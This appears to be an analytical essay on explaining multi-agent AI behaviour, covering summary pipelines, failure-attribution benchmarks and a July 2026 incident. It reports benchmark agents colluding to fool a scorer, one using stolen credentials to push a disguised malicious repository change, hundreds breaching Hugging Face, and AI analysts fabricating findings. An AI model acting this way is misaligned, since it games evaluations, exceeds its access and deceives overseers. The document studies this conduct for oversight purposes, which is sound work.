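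They began by removing one transistor at a time to see whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game may happen to need an operation that the others don't, so this result doesn't show that the chip has transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong.

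Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five examples Jonas and Kording show were not directly related to brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence found some real connections between regions of the chip and missed others. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Jonas and Kording still conclude that the results fell well short of a satisfying understanding.

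They could judge this because engineers already understand the chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to operate on numbers held in small stores called registers. The registers and the arithmetic unit are made of transistors, but this description hardly mentions individual ones. A register's behaviour follows from its parts, but people still need the concept of a register to understand the whole chip.

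The removals also complicate the case for interventions. "Without this transistor, Donkey Kong doesn't start" is a true causal claim, but it is misleading about what the transistor does. An investigator who deletes the planner and sees no release on Friday could make the same mistake by concluding that the planner sets the date. Perhaps any agent could have started the discussion, and the planner happened to go first.

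But the comparison has limits. Engineers designed the chip in modules, so a good higher-level description of it existed. A group of agents may settle questions in a way nobody designed, and the group may have no neat parts. The log is also easier to read than the chip's voltages because much of it is in English, including the agents' stated reasons. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they simulated only the games starting up and used fairly traditional methods, and they warn against generalising from processors to brains. Some popular methods failed on complete data in their study, but other methods might succeed, and the result is not evidence that the missing concepts in another system will be beliefs or aims.

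### When no short description exists

A trained neural network is more like an AI agent than an old processor is. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that programmers can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the programmers have a complete description of the network, including every weight and operation, and can run any experiment they like on it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

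Lillicrap and Kording think understanding has so far required a compact description. In tic-tac-toe, three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go equally well, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that each additional rule would still improve play. They expect systems with broad abilities to be hard to compress because the world is full of arbitrary facts, such as what balloons are made of and who tends to hold them.

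This warning applies to holists as much as to individualists. Holists who say the log is too detailed to understand assume that a shorter description of the group would be accurate. People often defend that assumption by analogy with gases, where temperature and pressure replace the positions of individual molecules. Lillicrap and Kording reply that molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

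Groups of AI agents fall somewhere in between. Copies of one model that remember only their last five encounters are quite like molecules, which may be why Flint and colleagues could predict their conventions with one equation. Agents that have worked for days on different tasks are less alike, even if they have the same weights. Group-level summaries will therefore probably work better for the first kind of group, and need more careful testing for the second.

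Lillicrap and Kording suggest studying how a network learns, because the training code is short even when a description of the trained network is not. For a multi-agent project, the equivalent is to study its set-up, including the prompts, the permissions and the rule that determines which messages reach which agent. Parts of the set-up can also be short, such as the one-line instruction to copy the most common date. Studying the set-up can explain a lot without using the full log or attributing an attitude to the group.

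The 2019 paper is about single networks, and researchers have since learned more about what happens inside them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses networks that first seem to memorise their training data and then suddenly begin to handle new cases. Their internal complexity usually falls at that point, which suggests that their solution has become more compact. But the same paper calls the study of these mechanisms "pre-paradigmatic", with many interesting results and little agreement on a framework. Simple systems can also have very short descriptions. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Researchers therefore have to find out for each system whether a short description exists.

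### Whether the need is merely practical

An individualist can accept all of this and still object that it is only about what readers need. Suppose the supervisor talks about the team only because nobody can follow thousands of model calls in a working week. A supervisor who thought a million times faster wouldn't need to mention the team, but the release would have happened for the same reasons. The individualist concludes that if a faster reader could leave the team out, the team was never among those reasons. Page numbers similarly help people use a long manual without explaining how the machine works.

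Railton's account gives this objection some support. He warns against treating every virtue of an explanation as an explanatory virtue, since one explanation may be easier to confirm, apply or translate into modern Greek without explaining anything better. He also distinguishes the content of the ideal text from the pragmatics of explanation, which covers what people in a given situation regard as explanatory. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, report that Wesley Salmon drew on Railton's ideas to argue that a purely pragmatic account leaves out objective relations of relevance. An individualist can use the same distinction to classify the agents' causal history as objective and talk of the team as pragmatic.

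This objection is strong, but it also applies to explanations that most individualists want to keep. "The tester believes the long tests can wait" is also a shortcut, because a fast enough reader could replace it with arithmetic on the tester's weights. If group beliefs belong to the reader for this reason, so do the beliefs of individual agents. An individualist who wants to explain events by what the five agents believed and did needs a different argument for stopping at that level.

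On some accounts of understanding, too, an explanation is not complete until someone can use it. Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign of intelligibility is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without calculating it exactly. The supervisor passes this test by saying, without a rerun, that clearing one file will not delay the release. But de Regt accepts that intelligibility depends on the skills of the people using the theory, so the objector can reply that de Regt has conceded the point.

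Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. Roughly, we understand something to the extent that we can produce a lot of accurate and useful information about it from a compact representation. On this view, a reader who memorised the whole log and looked up every answer, however quickly, would not understand the release just by doing so. The objector may say that Wilkenfeld has defined understanding to suit beings with limited memory. That seems fair if the reader only has to report what happened, but less convincing if the reader also has to handle new cases, since the log contains no answers about those.

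Michael Strevens offers the best reply, because he makes the selection of details part of explanation itself. For Strevens, to understand an event is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and a correct explanation contains only what made a difference, however fast its reader is. We start with a full causal account and remove or generalise details as long as the account still shows how the causes produced the event. We can remove the planner's exact wording, because other words would have had the same effect, and perhaps also the identity of the three agents who had Friday in their files.

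In the Friday case, this procedure might end with "most of the agents had the same date, and an agent with an empty date copies the most common one". This describes a pattern across the group without ascribing an aim to it. So Strevens's account can justify leaving out individual details without justifying the claim that the team wanted anything. To justify that claim, the holist also needs evidence that the agents would get round other sorts of obstacles, for example by finding another way to publish on Friday if their usual tool failed.

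The objection therefore works against group terms that only save reading time, but not when the supervisor asks why one outcome occurred rather than another and the group-level fact is what would have been different had the other occurred. The supervisor's interests determine which question to ask, but reading speed doesn't affect which answer to that question is correct.

### What a far more capable reader would show

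The faster reader that the individualist imagines may soon exist. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a superhuman AI might one day understand networks that people can't. If such a reader explained agents' conduct without group terms, that would be good evidence that we need those terms because of our limitations. Dennett thought that even his Martians would need the concept of belief, but they were a thought experiment, and a real test would be more persuasive.

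Investigators would have to look at how the reader reaches its answers. Forbidding it to write "the team wants" and checking whether its forecasts stay accurate would not be enough, because it could use a substitute such as "the date that the files keep returning to", or keep a similar summary in its internal states. Investigators could start by measuring how its computation grows with the number of agents. If it uses about as much as rerunning every agent would, it is probably simulating them and may not need a group-level summary. If it uses far less, it must be using some kind of shortcut. Some outcomes may be derivable only by simulation, whatever vocabulary the reader uses.

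If there is a shortcut, researchers would next need to find out what it represents. They could look for an internal state of the reader that is the same whenever the team has settled on Friday, whether the agents voted, copied one another or deferred to the planner. They could then change that state to represent Monday and see whether the reader's forecasts change for all five agents at once. If so, the reader is using something very like the idea of a team's aim, regardless of the words in its output. If the forecasts depend only on separate summaries of the five agents, and remain accurate when new agents join or the work is organised in new ways, the individualist has the better case.

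A positive result would show that this reader uses a group-level concept, but another reader might manage without one. A language model might also describe agents in group terms simply because it learned from human writing, which is full of statements about what companies and governments want. A better test would use a reader trained only on agent logs from which researchers had removed all talk of groups. If that reader still developed an internal state that tracked the team's aim, and disabling that state made its forecasts worse, neither human slowness nor human ways of speaking could explain why it needed the concept.

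## Using automated summaries of agent logs

When a log is too long to read, investigators currently rely on language models trained on ordinary human writing, and mostly see the models' summaries. If a summary contains a phrase like "the team decided," the idea of a team may come from the log, the investigator's instructions, or the model's writing habits. Investigators need to know which before they treat the phrase as evidence that explaining the agents' behavior requires referring to groups.

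### From log to narrative

A typical pipeline splits the log into pieces, labels the pieces, clusters the labels, counts them, and writes a narrative. Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, does some of these steps. Its users describe a behaviour in plain English, and the tool searches transcripts for it and groups the matches. Suppose the five agents of the software project wrote 1,000 messages in a week, and the supervisor uses such a pipeline to find out what happened.

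The program can split the log by agent or by conversation. A piece from one agent may contain "fine by me" without the proposal it answers. A whole conversation has several authors, so a single label for it has to describe several agents.

Next, a model labels each piece using a list of categories. Suppose the list is "coding", "testing" and "coordination", and the coder writes "I'll take the login page". The message is coordination if the coder is telling the other agents to leave the page alone, and coding if the coder is only planning its own work. A different scheme could record whom each message addresses and whether that agent replied, which would cover the same message without any category for joint activity.

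The model then finds 140 messages about the deadline and names the cluster. "Messages that mention Friday" and "team push for a Friday release" fit these messages equally well, but the second name attributes a goal to the team, and nobody has tested whether the team has one.

A count of messages can hide who wrote them. The 140 messages about Friday were 14% of the week's total, but if the planner wrote 90 of them, most came from one agent. Counting the agents who wrote about Friday would give a different impression.

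Finally, the model writes, "The team spent the week pushing for Friday." It may have received only the cluster names and counts, in which case the sentence can accurately summarize its input even though the log doesn't support it.

### How METR's analysts worked

The investigators from METR and Redwood used the same steps on a much larger scale. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading, often by managing nested trees of sub-agents. Over six days they used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

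Much of this work consisted of twelve sweeps over all the transcripts, each looking for one kind of behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in chunks that fitted into its input. For each chunk, it listed the relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then described how common the behaviour was. One sweep looked for large joint projects and another for team structures. A sweep for team structures will describe whatever it finds as a team structure, even if it finds few examples. METR did not have time to read much of the analysis from either sweep, so these two sweeps probably had little influence on its report.

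The investigators also supplied group-level description. They gave an agent rough notes on the "workstreams" they had already identified, and the agent developed the notes into a scheme with 56 subcategories, which METR calls flawed but detailed. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned each message to a workstream. Calling something a workstream already treats messages from different agents as parts of one effort, so a chart of workstreams can't be independent evidence that the effort was joint.

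The investigators made a simpler count of coordination by using text patterns to find messages whose opening marker was followed by a word such as HOLD, PLAN, CLAIM, VETO or VERIFY. They found 3,810 in the period, or roughly 5 to 6% of messages other than files. Anyone can inspect this rule, and applying it takes no judgement about groups. But it depends heavily on the opening word, so it can include a VERIFY message that coordinates nothing, and it counts an ASK message as a question even if the message proposes a division of labour.

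### The errors the investigators found

METR describes several mistakes by its analysts that the investigators did not notice for some time. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure. Another invented the differences it reported between two sets of transcripts. An early sweep for deception missed the agents' falsified tool calls, and a later sweep designed to find tampering still missed several cases.

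The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it said the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from the board.

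In that reply, "the board" means the other agents on the message board, as METR explains, but it sounds like a body with the authority to approve things. The group term suggested a legitimacy that the messages did not justify. If the analyst had written "some other agents on the same unsanctioned board agreed", the approval would hardly have seemed like an excuse.

METR is concerned that its analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents' activities were, but it does not estimate by how much. It also could not rule out that the analysts lied, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack, although METR noticed no specific case of lying.

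METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But it also says that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Investigators in this position can't carefully read everything themselves, so they need to know how far to trust the summaries.

### Why rare behaviour looks common

A labeller with no bias towards groups can still make a log look more coordinated than it was. Suppose that 5% of the project's 1,000 messages are really about coordination. The labeller has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the real cases, and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. Then:

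real cases flagged = 50 × 0.90 = 45

other messages flagged = 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

The labeller flags about 92 messages, and just over half of them have nothing to do with coordination. The supervisor would also think coordination makes up 9% of the log, nearly twice the true share. The problem gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer, even though the labeller is equally good in every row of this table.

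| True share of coordination | Real cases flagged | Other messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

The error can be much larger when the summary counts agents instead of messages. Suppose the 1,000 messages came from 50 agents, each of which sent 20, and the pipeline counts an agent as coordinating if the labeller flags any of its messages. If the errors are independent, an agent that never coordinated has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false flag. The summary could therefore show that most agents coordinated when only a few did.

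The July investigation had similar problems with rare behaviour. The sweep for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten hits, but METR judged only three to six of them to be real. A search for "trip-wires", scripts that agents set up to report on how the test was scored, matched 351 messages. METR expects most of these to be false positives, because the search patterns could not distinguish a real report from an agent setting off its own script by accident.

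Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured the same effect in a detector that uses a model's internal states to flag failed runs. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a quarter of its alerts were correct when 5% of runs failed, and 6% when 1% failed. They recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review.

If the supervisor knows the labeller's error rates, they can correct the total:

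true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that gives (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is right. But the correction doesn't identify the real cases, so it can't help a narrative built from examples.

A second labeller could help with that. If it has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, about 94% of the messages that both flag will be true positives. But two copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement could be small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that combining several automated readers does not by itself make their attributions reliable.

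### Asking for one agent and one step

Other researchers use language models to explain failures instead of summarising whole logs. The MAST taxonomy sorts failures in multi-agent systems into 14 types. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), it draws on over 1,600 run records and suggests that coordination breakdowns and flaws in system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. This is some reason to look beyond single agents, but a labeller who loosely applies a taxonomy with a category for coordination breakdowns will find some, so MAST's counts need the same corrections as the supervisor's.

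In failure attribution, by contrast, a model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the decisive step. This directly tests individual-level explanation, because the answer has to be a single agent's action. The best-known benchmark, Who&When, contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by people and others assembled by an algorithm.

Models are much better at identifying the agent responsible for a failure than the step responsible. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that in human-designed systems, DeepSeek-R1 identified the right agent in 53 to 57% of failures but the right step in only 7 to 13%. In the other systems, it identified the right agent in 65 to 67% and the right step in 30 to 31%. Newer methods do better. Naagarajan and Streif compare the best published results for identifying steps with rules that always pick the same position, whatever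 the log contains.

| Who&When failures | Best published accuracy for the step | Best fixed-position rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed systems | 28% | 12%, always the last step |
| Algorithm-generated systems | 52% | 16%, always the first step |

The best methods therefore extract real information from the log, but still miss the labelled step in about half the cases or more. Several features of these tests weaken any holist conclusion that explanations in terms of single agents don't work.

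Even people don't fully agree on which component and step are responsible for a failure. In TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, annotators' initial agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In another benchmark, TRAIL, 81% of 143 records contained more than one marked error, and the average was about four. A model can name a real error and still score zero because the annotators chose a different one.

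The definition of "decisive" matters too. Naagarajan and Streif studied failures of a single agent that served simulated customers. By replaying the runs, they could verify a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still achievable, and by convention the benchmark labels the point where it gave up as decisive. When they explained this convention to a judge model, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of failures and from 5% to 31% on another. Most of its errors had come from using a different definition, not from misunderstanding the log.

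If no step by any member of a group made a failure inevitable, that is not evidence that the group collectively caused it. Most of the failures in these results had no such step either, and each involved only one agent.

A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, avoids disputes over the label by creating the failures. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then injects an error. *ReCast* (2026) reports that it keeps a run only if the error turns success into failure. The injected step is then a cause in the sense that the run would have succeeded without it. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs and 18 types of error, including coordination failures.

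However, the injected errors are easy to recognise in some of these runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the two agent systems in the benchmark that record reasoning. A simple classifier that read each step without seeing the rest of the run found the faulty step in 95 to 100% of cases. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the runs from one of these systems. A model may therefore score well on these runs by recognising the injected error, without understanding how the agents affected one another.

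The design also guarantees that every failure has a cause in one agent's step, so it can't show how often failures in ordinary projects have such a cause. Even when they do, other agents may matter. If someone injects an error into the coder's work and the reviewer approves it without looking, the injected error caused the failure, but a supervisor may reasonably want to change how the project reviews code.

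The effect of better records gives individualists some support. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% on TraceElephant when models received full records, including the agents' inputs, instead of outputs alone. If more complete logs make it easier to identify the responsible agent, some of the low scores reflect missing data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that an agent is "sometimes the wrong causal unit", but it advises ruling out faults in the test and the software environment before blaming an agent, and those faults don't require a group-level explanation either.

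None of these benchmarks compares individual attribution with a group-level explanation of the same failure. Low scores for individual attribution therefore show that the task is difficult for current methods, but not that group-level explanations would do better.

### Checking a sentence about the group

Suppose the supervisor's summary includes the sentence "The team decided to drop the long tests." The most useful check is to ask for the messages the sentence is based on and read them. There might be two, one in which the tester proposed dropping the tests and one in which the coder replied "fine". If the pipeline can't supply any messages, the sentence should come out of the report.

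Tracing a summary's claims back to the log is especially important when the summary mentions consent. METR describes an agent that announced a risky plan, gave other agents about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none had replied. The summary "The board raised no objection" would be true, but a reader would probably assume that other agents had considered the plan.

The supervisor can then rewrite the sentence with named agents: "The tester proposed dropping the long tests, the coder agreed, and the other three did not reply." The original sentence was rather poor shorthand for this version, which keeps everything the supervisor needs and adds that three agents were silent.

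"The team kept to Friday after the supervisor cleared the tester's file" is harder to rewrite. Naming the individual agents leaves out whether the team would still have kept to Friday if other agents had held the date. If reruns show that it would have, the supervisor should either keep "the team" or state that fact separately.

Repeating the analysis with a different category scheme also helps. In the July incident, one classifier found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. METR thinks the stricter figure is probably too low. Either figure supports the claim that many agents were interested, but the claim that about half were depends on the scheme. For claims about groups, one of the schemes should have no categories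 for teams or joint projects. If the supervisor can still see a division of labour in the record of who wrote to whom and who did what, the labels did not create it.

Finally, a supervisor should check a random sample of the labels by hand. Checking only highly rated examples isn't enough, because the model chose them for being striking. In the project with 1,000 messages, the supervisor could read all 92 flagged ones in an hour or two and find that about half are wrong. Estimating how many cases the labeller missed takes more work, because there were only five among roughly 900 unflagged messages. A random sample of 100 would usually contain one or none, so the supervisor would have to read several hundred to get a useful estimate.

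### Whether group terms return because they are needed

After all these checks, a summary may still contain sentences about the team. Holists can argue that this is significant because the model had access to every message and could have named the agents instead. METR's investigators named dozens of agents in their report and followed some of them hour by hour, but they also wrote that the board achieved certain milestones and experimented with certain methods. People who know the individual details and still use group terms seem to find those terms useful.

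An individualist can reply that the model may use group terms only out of a habit it picked up from human writing. It would then describe any set of cooperating programs in the same way, whether or not the description explained anything. The investigators' use of group terms isn't independent evidence, since much of what they knew came from the model's summaries. They also have the same habits as other human writers and, like anyone with limited time, had practical reasons to use group terms.

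Holists may answer that people developed these habits because group terms help them predict what companies and governments do. That is plausible, but the habits come from cases where nobody had a complete log. The model could keep using terms that helped people make up for missing data, even when it has a complete log.

Many of the July agents wrote about "peers" and "the collective", and one reasoned that it should obey the collective. A summary that repeats "the collective" is using the agents' own term, and leaving it out would misdescribe that agent's reasoning. An individualist can accept this, because a sentence such as "The agent volunteered because it thought the collective expected it to" describes what one agent thought, and it can be true even if the collective expected nothing. The agents are also language models trained on human writing, so their choice of words may reflect the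 same habits as the summary's.

The supervisor can test whether the pipeline describes a team even when there isn't one by giving it a log with no group in it. Five agents could each work on the same project without any contact, and a program could merge their records into one log in chronological order. The merged log would have the same vocabulary as a real team's log. Suppose the pipeline writes "the team decided" for 90 of 100 logs from real teams and 80 of 100 merged logs. The phrase is then only 1.125 times as likely to appear when there is a team as when there isn't, so it should hardly change the supervisor's mind. If it appears for only 10 of the merged logs, it is nine times as likely for a real team, and is fairly good evidence that the agents interacted.

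A summary that names individual agents could also report their interactions, so evidence that the agents interacted doesn't show that an explanation needs to refer to the group. To test whether group terms help, the supervisor could give some readers a summary that uses them and others a summary of the same length that names the agents and describes their messages. All the readers would then answer questions about parts of the log that neither summary covers, such as what happened after a new agent joined. If the readers given group terms did better, and the result held across several projects and summarising models, the terms would be contributing more than a familiar way of writing. If both sets of readers did equally well, the supervisor could use whichever summary was easier to check against the log, usually the one that names agents.

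## Applying the checks to the July 2026 message-board incident

The July incident is a harder case than the five-agent software project. The investigators had most of the record but could not rerun the agents, and they often described the agents as a group, as when METR writes that "the board believed" something about the test.

### From one request for help to 700 attackers

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, by using one specified weakness in one program. Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't give access to the flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of about 30–40% of its target programs.

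Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way, so they started looking for a general way to fool the scorer.

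The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and became the board's main organiser. On 11 July, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others joined the attack, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

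Commentators disagree about what the incident was. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* says that the agents built an organisation with a sprawling hierarchy. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who sees a culture of "emergent cooperation" that lets AI systems act as a swarm and alter their own goals. By contrast, VUB, a university in Brussels, reports that its professor Ann Dooms argues that describing the agents in human terms shields serious technical blunders from scrutiny. Contraptions describes the dispute as being over whether the incident showed a "machine civilization" or an ordinary security failure.

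Such broad descriptions are hard to test. Four narrower statements are easier to check, partly because they make different kinds of claim.

| Statement | Kind of claim | Bridge principle it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The board believed the scorer would read the transcripts | A group attitude | A condition for group belief, such as a claim standing on the board unopposed |
| Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% | An aggregate statistic | Only a rule for who counts as being on the board and as taking part |
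| Agents followed conventions of hold, veto and ownership | A shared norm | Agents mostly comply, expect others to comply, and treat breaches as faults |
| Some agents risked their own tasks for the good of the collective | Attitudes of individual agents toward a group | None for the agents' motives; a measure of group benefit if the writer means that the group really gained |

Nobody can run the most direct tests of these statements, because OpenAI has withdrawn the internal model that most of the agents used. Investigators could try the tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the other agents used and which is still available, but the results might not apply to the withdrawn model.

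### The belief about the scorer

As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts. The agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. So the way the scorer actually worked can't explain why they spent days trying to fool it, and any explanation has to mention a belief. This doesn't settle whether the belief was the board's or only that of individual agents.

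The log contains many messages and private thoughts that express the belief. The first agent told its successor that the board could produce the flag but that the scorer was strict. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at theirs. But none of METR's twelve automated searches of the transcripts counted how many agents held the belief, so we don't know whether it passes the majority test for group belief. The unopposed-claim test seems to fit better, because agents passed the claim on and newcomers used it, but an investigator would still have to search the board for objections to the claim.

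Inferring the number of believers from what agents did would be risky. Agent 49903 had a flag that it thought was very probably correct, and was considering a risky extra measure before submitting it. It reasoned that a strict judge would reject the extra measure too, and that the measure would help only in the unlikely case that the flag was wrong. It decided against the measure. This choice was sensible whether or not the agent expected a strict judge, so we can't infer from it what the agent expected.

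The obvious individual-level rule is that each agent reached the same mistaken conclusion from the same evidence. Many had read the paper describing ExploitGym. Their instructions also said that they would fail if they used any other approach. That might have led even an agent with no access to the paper to expect some kind of check. The agents could have made the same mistake without consulting one another, as students do when their textbooks contain the same misprint.

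An investigator could test this by giving copies of the model the task with and without the paper, and with and without the board.

| | With the board | Without the board |
|---|---|---|
| With the paper | Agents could have learned of a strict scorer from either source | If they still expect one, they don't need the board |
| Without the paper | If they still expect one, they don't need the paper | If they still expect one, it comes from their instructions or training |

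If the belief spread through the board, the investigator could also post a credible correction there and see whether agents stopped trying to fool the scorer. A correction given privately to one agent might not last, because the agent would keep reading messages that assumed the opposite.

An incident report could replace METR's phrase with "the agents that discussed scoring generally expected the scorer to read their transcripts", and readers would still understand why the agents did the work. The replacement would lose something only if tests showed that the board kept the belief going when individual agents doubted it. The published evidence doesn't establish that, so for now "the board believed" is best treated as shorthand.

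### The rise in participation

The second statement is a count of agents, so it doesn't imply that the group had a mind, but it depends on which agents are included. METR's "over 90%" is a share of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board at any time, about 58% took part. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the attackers were at most 3.5% of the total. All three percentages can be correct, but "over 90% of the agents joined" would mislead a reader who thought it meant all the agents taking the test. METR adds that some of the 90% may have taken part only briefly.

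The log contains a fairly clear sequence of events. In the early hours of 11 July, one agent found the way in, and another repeated the method and posted it. A third dropped its own project, sent an alert, and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. Participation climbed quickly from about 06:00, with the largest number joining between 08:00 and 09:00, and surged again at about noon.

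At least two individual-level rules could produce such a rise. An agent might join because it reads that the method works and expects to find something useful, or because it sees that many others have joined. METR had AI analysts label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
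| A solution to the agent's task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

These figures favour the first rule. Nearly all the agents sought something that would help with their own tasks, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. But METR didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and an agent that was copying others might not have said so. One agent justified continuing the attack partly by noting that its peers were doing it.

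Comparing when each agent read the news with when it joined would help, but not enough to separate the rules, because agents that read the board later saw both more attackers and more reports of success. A rerun could vary these separately. One copy of the model would see the confirmed method with no sign that anyone else had joined, and another would see hundreds of agents joining with no confirmation that the method worked.

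Whichever rule is right, the individual-level account explains the rise as well as the statistic does and is better for finding its cause. The statistic is still useful because it gives the scale of the response. An account of only the three agents that started the rush would leave out that hundreds of others were ready to follow. If the same rise occurred in reruns where different agents made and announced the discovery, the explanation should mention that readiness. But the readiness could be a disposition that each agent had, so the percentages don't support calling it the board's decision.

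### Holds, vetoes and owners

Agents on the board used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a plan, and "owner" for the agent in charge of something. METR describes a team with a shared file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule. It recalled that another agent had once waited a while in an emergency before acting, so it announced a countdown. Nobody vetoed the plan, and D restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

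The convention also crossed boundaries between roles. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing a stranger to request access to data. Another vetoed the email as a form of social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. (Both were using systems they had no permission to use, so this says little about their ethics in general.)

In another case, an agent issued a hold and then found that another agent had overwritten its work. It described the other agent as reckless or malicious, and decided to reverse the change and post a veto. The convention failed here, but that doesn't show there was no convention. If holds were only a habit, an exception would surprise the agent but give it nothing to complain about. The complaint suggests that the agent thought others ought to comply. A different agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and still complied with it.

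METR doesn't report how often agents complied. It counted coordination messages by their opening words, which doesn't show whether any agent obeyed them. To measure compliance, an investigator would have to identify agents that read a hold and otherwise had reason to act, then compare how often they waited with how often similar agents waited when there was no hold.

A sceptic can explain compliance without a group norm, because every copy of the model already knew from human writing what "hold", "veto" and "owner" mean. If a copy new to the board obeys its first HOLD message as reliably as the others do, the agents may have known the convention before they joined. To test whether the group can establish a norm, researchers could replace HOLD with an invented word and see whether newcomers learn to obey it by watching the others.

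The history of mailboxes on the board provides some evidence of this kind. On 9 July, an agent created a folder for its messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, made its own folder and told others how to use it, and this one gradually received replies. About eight hours after that, a third agent made a similar folder, and within minutes a fourth looked at it and copied the format. The log therefore contains both independent invention, which one would expect from copies of a model, and a practice spreading from agent to agent.

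The agents also began signing messages cryptographically after cases of mistaken identity. On 13 July, 19 agents posted the keys needed to check their signatures within about two and a quarter hours. METR found one agent that acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature, which suggests that a signature can give a message authority even when the recipient doesn't verify it.

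Norms are the strongest of the four cases for keeping a group-level term. Without the ownership rule, a reader would have trouble understanding why D hesitated to restore a file that its team needed. Saying that D expected its teammates to object would only restate the rule as one of D's expectations. If reruns showed that agents respect a hold no matter who issues it, the norm would explain their conduct better than a list of who deferred to whom. It still wouldn't follow that the board wanted or believed anything, just as drivers can share rules about giving way without forming a group that has aims.

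### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents agreed to experiments that could end their own runs but might give the others useful information. An agent normally can't find out what happens after it submits its answer, because it stops running. Using the board, an agent could arrange for information to reach others after it had stopped. METR believes an agent working alone could not have run some of these experiments.

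That was a real advantage of having many agents, but the explanation of why any one of them volunteered can remain individual. Suppose an agent gives up a chance *c* of passing its own task. The experiment raises the chance of passing by *d* for each of *n* other agents, and the volunteer gives another agent's success a weight *w* compared with its own. It should volunteer if

w × n × d > c

If w is 0.01, n is 500 and d is 0.01, the left side is 0.05. An agent will then volunteer if it thinks its own chance is 2%, but not if it thinks its chance is 30%. So a small concern for others is enough to make an agent volunteer if it has little to lose.

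This fits what METR reports. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. Recruiters and other agents reminded volunteers that they were "poisoned" and would probably fail anyway. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero. Agent 49903 first proposed a type of experiment that many others then tried, but removed its own version minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high.

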